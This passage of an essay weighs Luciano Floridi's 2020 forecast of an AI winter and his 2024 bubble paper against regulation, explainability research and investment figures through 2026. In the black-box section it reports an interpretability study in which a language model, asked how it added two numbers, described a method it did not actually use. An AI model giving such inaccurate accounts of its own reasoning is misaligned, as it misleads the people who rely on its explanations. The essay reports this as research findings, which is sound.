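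He was still dismissive in the autumn of 2026. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos' *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda* (2026), an interview that the Brazilian institute published on 3 December, takes its title from his view that talk of an AI apocalypse is the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed. He had told ISSNAF that enthusiasts and prophets of doom "work as allies" because both present AI as an intelligence on its way to surpassing people. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. The accusation also does not fit Good, who was writing decades before there was an AI industry with products to promote.

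Floridi does think some fears are justified. In Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), a report from November, he lists who controls what, the data, and the effect on the environment. He also speaks of a "good fear" of AI as an extremely powerful tool. He is closer to Russell here than his language suggests, because both fear the tool's power, though Floridi is concerned with which people will control it and Russell with whether anyone will be in control.

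### Law that always comes too late

The second claim Floridi calls a myth is that law can never catch up with AI. He replies that norms concern the direction of innovation, not its speed, since people who like where they are heading "cannot go there quickly enough". He adds that legislation was on its way, at least in the European Union. A year earlier he had called this an uncontroversial prediction.

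The legislation did come. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, four and a half years after the letter. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on high-risk ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August. Under the original timetable, most of the rules for high-risk uses would have applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

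This history offers support to both sides. Floridi was right that legislators would act, and the Act does set a direction. But the Commission's first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and they caught up because the bill happened to still be under negotiation.

Direction and speed are also harder to separate than Floridi suggests. A duty to test a system before release steers companies towards safer products but also slows them down. In an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Perfil*, Fontevecchia (2026) quotes Floridi as saying that people should not try to slow AI, but should adopt it intelligently and critically. That makes sense if the risks are familiar ones that courts and regulators can correct after the first harm. Speed would matter a great deal if a mistake were irreversible, so his answer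 to the second myth depends on his answer to the first.

### The black box

The third claim is that AI is a "magic black box" that nobody could ever explain. Floridi replies that explanation depends on choosing the right level of abstraction, which means deciding what to observe and what to ignore. City traffic is also a black box to anyone who wants to know why every driver is there at that moment, but a planner can still explain the rush hour.

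For the tools, he cites *The Explanation Game*, a paper with David Watson that was then forthcoming. Watson and Floridi treat explanation as a game in which players work together, through rounds of questions and answers, to explain a program's prediction. The players judge each candidate explanation by its accuracy, simplicity and relevance to the person asking. These criteria often conflict, because a fully accurate explanation may be too complicated to use. The players therefore look for explanations that they cannot improve in one respect without making them worse in another, and they repeat the search at different levels of abstraction. A customer refused a loan may want to know what change in her finances would have reversed the decision, while the bank's engineer needs a quite different explanation. Watson and Floridi also describe obstacles that can stop the players from getting past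 a certain point.

The traffic analogy makes the problem look easier than it is. A planner already knows that traffic consists of drivers with places to go, but researchers studying a large neural network start with billions of numbers set by training and must first find out which patterns among them mean anything. Researchers at Anthropic tried this with one of the company's language models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found that when the model added two small numbers, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

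That is enough to refute the claim Floridi attacked, that nobody could ever explain such systems. But he also wrote as if explaining a system were mostly a matter of choosing a level of abstraction, when finding one that describes the system accurately is an unsolved research problem. The model's explanation of how it did arithmetic, for example, was simple and relevant but wrong.

### A shared ethical framework

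Floridi rejected doubts that a common ethical framework was possible, saying that the EU, China and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had already converged on very similar principles. He cited a 2019 paper he wrote with Josh Cowls, which compared six sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and reduced them to five. Four come from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The fifth, explicability, requires that people can understand how a system works and that someone is accountable for it. The other four depend on it because, for example, people can't tell whether a system treats them justly without some idea of how it makes decisions.

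The principles had some influence. Floridi sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines rest on four very similar principles: autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. He told ISSNAF that these guidelines became the ethical frame of the AI Act. He is describing the success of his own work, but the Act's preamble partly supports his claim, since it refers to the guidelines while describing their principles as non-binding. Companies must instead obey the bans and detailed duties that legislators negotiated later.

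Governments can also endorse similar principles and write very different laws. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values", a duty with no counterpart in the AI Act. The OECD's principles are not legally binding. Floridi claimed only that the shared principles offered "a common platform for further agreements", and within the EU they helped prepare for a law. Disagreements are harder to resolve when two principles conflict, as when the most accurate medical system is also the hardest to explain, because a regulator cannot tell from a list of five principles which one should take priority.

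## The forecast from 2020 to 2026

If a new winter had followed the 2020 letter, private investment, public research funding, research activity or press coverage would have fallen. Floridi's mild definition requires only that investors become choosier and journalists turn to other topics, while the usual definition requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest.

### The investment record

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the fullest yearly figures. Its broadest measure, corporate investment, combines private funding rounds, acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings worldwide. The table compares corporate investment with private funding alone and with US federal spending on AI, all in billions of dollars.

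| Year | All corporate investment | Private funding only | US federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 103 | 58 | 0.8 |
| 2020 | 222 | 74 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 361 | 145 | 2.4 |
| 2022 | 253 | 113 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 201 | 104 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 253 | 151 | 5.9 |
| 2025 | 582 | 345 | no figure |

Corporate investment fell by 44 percent between 2021 and 2023, a drop that resembles a winter only in isolation. More than half of the fall came from acquisitions, which dropped from $175 billion to $82 billion. Private funding fell by 28 percent and stayed well above its 2020 level. Even at its lowest, in 2023, total investment was almost twice its 2019 level.

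The main cause was probably the bursting of a bubble in highly valued start-ups, rather than disappointment with AI. According to an opinion piece in Mind Matters (2024), AI hype had "almost died in 2022" after the bubble burst. The bubble had raised the prices of many kinds of technology companies, and AI companies suffered with the rest. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and press coverage of AI soared while total investment was still falling. The months before that release are the best candidate for a winter in Floridi's mild sense, but they were few, and he had not foreseen the cause.

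No period since 2020 meets the usual definition of an AI winter. US federal spending on AI rose every year through 2024, when it reached about seven times its 2019 level. European governments awarded AI contracts worth about $1.25 billion in 2024, up from $0.2 billion in 2019, although Stanford HAI warns that many of these records give a contract's maximum value instead of the sum spent. Stanford HAI also reports that researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, 6 percent more than the year before, and that attendance at the main AI conferences passed 100,000 in 2025. Press attention is harder to measure. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how the media hyped ChatGPT, suggests that excitement about chatbots has passed its peak but that the hype continues.

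American science as a whole has come closer to a funding winter than AI has. The White House's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the National Science Foundation by 55.8 percent while holding AI funding level, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress largely refused, and the administration asked for similar cuts for 2027, according to FABBS's *President's FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). Scientific American reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that total research funding would fall in 2027 but pledged $5 billion for AI in science. General cuts could still hurt AI researchers, because the National Science Foundation and the health department each supply about 40 percent of federal AI grants.

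### The 2024 bubble paper

In September 2024 Floridi, by then at Yale University, published a second warning, *Why the AI Hype is Another Tech Bubble*. A tech bubble is a rise in the prices of technology companies beyond what their earnings justify, and it usually ends in a fall. Floridi had used the word "bubble" differently in 2020, to mean being out of touch, when he described winter as the stage at which technology, business and the media leave their "warm and comfortable bubble".

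PPC Land, a news site for the marketing industry, lists the five earlier bubbles that Floridi compared with AI: internet companies in the late 1990s, telecommunications from 1996 to 2002, Chinese technology shares in 2014 and 2015, cryptocurrency from 2011 to 2024, and technology shares during the pandemic. He found five features in all of them, and then in AI:

1. A disruptive technology is at the center. Companies market AI as a solution for every industry.
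2. Speculation runs ahead of reality. OpenAI had reportedly spent $8.5 billion on training and staff by July 2024 and was heading for a $5 billion loss. A month later, investors trading its existing shares valued it at more than $100 billion.
3. New measures of value replace the old ones. Instead of comparing a company's price with its earnings, investors looked at the size of its models, their scores on benchmarks, and the "stars" that programmers award to software on the site GitHub.
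4. Members of the public buy in, as more and more of them were doing with AI.
5. Regulation lags behind. The EU had only just approved its AI Act, and the United States relied largely on the states.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third features, because the others also fit technologies whose investors did well. The fifth is an odd sign of a bubble, since the AI Act governs what AI systems may do to people and has little effect on what investors pay for shares. It also fits awkwardly with the letter, in which Floridi had dismissed the idea that law would never catch up with AI. He could reply that law can lag behind AI and still catch up eventually.

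The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. Floridi had already classed all five as bubbles. To test whether the five features predict a crash, he would also need to look at booms that lasted, such as the one in relational databases, and show that they lacked some of these features. Cryptocurrency is also a doubtful case, because by his dates the bubble lasted 13 years, and prices crashed and recovered more than once in that time.

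Floridi's comparison with electricity is more useful because it explains how investors may have paid for gains that are real but distant, which the letter did not. The first power stations opened in the 1880s and some factories adopted electricity over the next two decades, but large gains in productivity came only in the 1910s and 1920s. DirectIndustry's *Is Generative AI Just Another Tech Bubble?* (2024) quotes Floridi's conclusion that AI will probably be quicker but still "a matter of many years, not months".

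Surveys since then partly support him. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88 percent of organizations said in 2025 that they used some form of AI. But in almost every business function, fewer than one in ten organizations were using AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) on a large scale. People have tried AI much faster than factories tried electricity, but reorganizing work around it is taking longer.

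Floridi is less convincing when he says, in a passage DirectIndustry quotes, that AI's earlier ups and downs were "technological and scientific, not financial and economical". The collapse of the Lisp machine industry in the late 1980s was a commercial failure as well as a technical one. He is right that far less money was at stake then.

Floridi's fear of what follows a crash links the paper to the letter. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, he warns that the market could overcorrect and bring on a new AI winter, and he thinks people can reduce the damage but not prevent the crash. PPC Land reports that he advises building sustainable businesses around real uses, keeping a balanced view of what AI can do, planning for the longer term, developing better regulation, and teaching the public more about technology and finance. This advice is sensible but too general to help an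 investor decide whether a particular company is overpriced.

In 2020 Floridi attacked false beliefs about what AI is and blamed commentators, but by 2024 he was criticizing companies' share prices and blaming speculation. The later claim does not depend on the earlier one, because a company can be overvalued even if its AI performs superbly. Even someone who expects superintelligence could therefore accept the bubble paper. The later claim is also easier to test, because listed companies' share prices and earnings are public.

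### A crash, a funding cut and a stall

People use the word "winter" for three different events: a fall in share prices, a cut in research funding, and a stall in what AI can do. In 2025 Nerlich noticed people making part of this distinction when they asked whether the bubble was in AI technology or in AI markets.

Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, so they can collapse while the technology keeps improving. The internet is the standard example. *Why the AI boom is unlike the dot-com boom* recalls that the crash that began in March 2000 destroyed more than $5 trillion in stock market value and that American unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent. People kept using the internet. Investors had been right about the technology but had misjudged who would profit from it. The economist Paul Krugman remembers an advertisement from the boom for Qwest, a telecommunications company,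 in which a dreary motel offered its guests every film and television program ever made. Streaming services have since more or less kept that promise.

The historian Thomas Haigh expects AI investors to be disappointed in the same way even if the technology lives up to the hype. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes*, he points to the American railroads, which transformed the country even though European investors had paid for far too many. J.P. Morgan made his fortune in the 1880s by buying the struggling lines cheaply.

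One reason for such losses is that most of the value of an invention goes to its users. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which economists asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up all generative AI tools for a month. In early 2026 the average user wanted $125, which comes to $172 billion a year across the country, much more than the companies earned there from generative AI. But half of the users would have accepted $11.40 or less, so a minority who value the tools very highly account for most of the total. The same chapter cites an older estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 3 percent of what their inventions are worth to society. If AI companies do no better, AI could be a poor investment even if the technology is a great success.

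AI has already been through a small version of the winter Floridi warns about. When the pandemic-era bubble on his list burst, investment in AI fell for two years. But federal funding rose throughout, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, its most successful product, in the middle of the slump.

A larger crash might do more harm to research than the dot-com crash did to the internet. By 2000 telecommunications companies had laid many of the cables, and others could use them cheaply after the owners went bankrupt. Existing AI models would also remain usable after a crash, but building better ones takes new spending on computers every year. OpenAI alone spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, nearly three times what the US government spent on all forms of AI the year before. Researchers in the earlier winters depended heavily on a few public agencies, whereas the leading laboratories now depend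 on investors. A fall in share prices could therefore cut their research budgets directly and slow technical progress.

### The bubble debate in 2025 and 2026

Corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, after some people had already declared the bubble over. In 2024 Tech Policy Press ran a discussion of the ethics of hype with the headline that the AI bubble was deflating, and pointed to buyers who had grown wary of tools that did not work as promised.

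By 2025 even people selling AI spoke of a bubble. *AI's double bubble trouble*, from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, quotes Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, who expected AI to transform the economy but thought "a lot of people will lose a lot of money". In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices looked stretched, especially those of technology companies focused on AI. In *History tells us betting on AI bubble is a bad idea*, O'Mahony cites the bank's concern and complains that almost nobody is making a profit from the technology.

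Investment in AI continued into 2026. Venture capitalists put $242 billion into AI companies in the first quarter, about 80 percent of all venture capital invested worldwide, according to *$242 Billion for AI Startups. Budget Cuts for AI Researchers* (Cummings, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. Four companies received $188 billion of it, including $122 billion for OpenAI, which was more than OpenAI's valuation in the summer of 2024.

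Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

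Floridi's evidence about OpenAI in 2024 no longer describes the leading companies well. An operating loss of about 3 percent of revenue is small for a company growing this fast, and customers are paying for something they want. The danger now is how much these companies have promised to spend. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet them only if it keeps growing quickly, but its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third.

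Falling costs make the outcome harder to judge. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Cheaper AI is worth using for more tasks, which brings in customers. But falling costs also let a rival soon offer last year's best performance for a fraction of the price, so a company has little time to earn back what it spent on a model.

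An AI winter in the usual sense, with funding and interest falling together, looks unlikely in the near future because both now have several independent supports. Millions of people pay for AI, and governments treat it as a contest with China and protect it while they cut other science. *Why the AI boom is unlike the dot-com boom* points out that some of the largest backers, such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, earn huge profits from other businesses and could survive a crash. There is also no sign of a technical stall.

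The case for a crash is stronger. Investors have concentrated their money in a few companies whose commitments assume years of rapid growth, and prices could fall sharply even if growth were good but slower than assumed. Peter Oppenheimer of the bank Goldman Sachs was calmer in 2024. According to DirectIndustry, he thought AI was attracting capital as canals and the telephone once had. His bank did not rule out a crash but, like Floridi, expected the technology to keep its value in the longer run.

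Floridi has since blamed the companies more directly. In New York on 10 November 2026, he said that the big technology companies had sold too many promises, according to the headline of Italpress' *Intelligenza artificiale, Floridi a New York* (2026). This is consistent with his view of AI as an extremely powerful tool, because a company can oversell a very good product. He was not forecasting a winter, and his claim is harder to dispute than anything he predicted in 2020. By the time he spoke, OpenAI's own chair had said that many investors would lose money.

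### A forecast without a date

Floridi's 2020 letter gave no date for the winter, so its forecast cannot strictly be proven wrong. Anyone who still expects the winter can say that it has not come yet. Drew McDermott took a greater risk in 1984, when he set his worst case five years ahead and named the projects that would collapse, so that anyone could check in 1989.

Floridi gave no date for the winter, but his forecast can still lose credibility. He wrote as if the winter were already on its way, so readers in 2020 would naturally have expected it within a few years. If they had allowed him the same five years as McDermott, they would have seen a short slump in investment and then the largest boom in the history of the field. By 2025 corporate investment was more than five times its 2019 level. A funder who had withdrawn because of the letter would have missed the boom. Judged over those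 five years, the forecast was wrong in the usual sense of winter and at best briefly right in the mild sense.

A crash in 2027 would support the bubble paper, which identified overpriced companies as the problem, although, like the letter, it gave no date. The crash would support the letter much less, because Floridi was writing in 2020 about hopes and fears surrounding the AI of the 2010s. Those did not lead to a winter before a new technology replaced them with larger hopes and fears.
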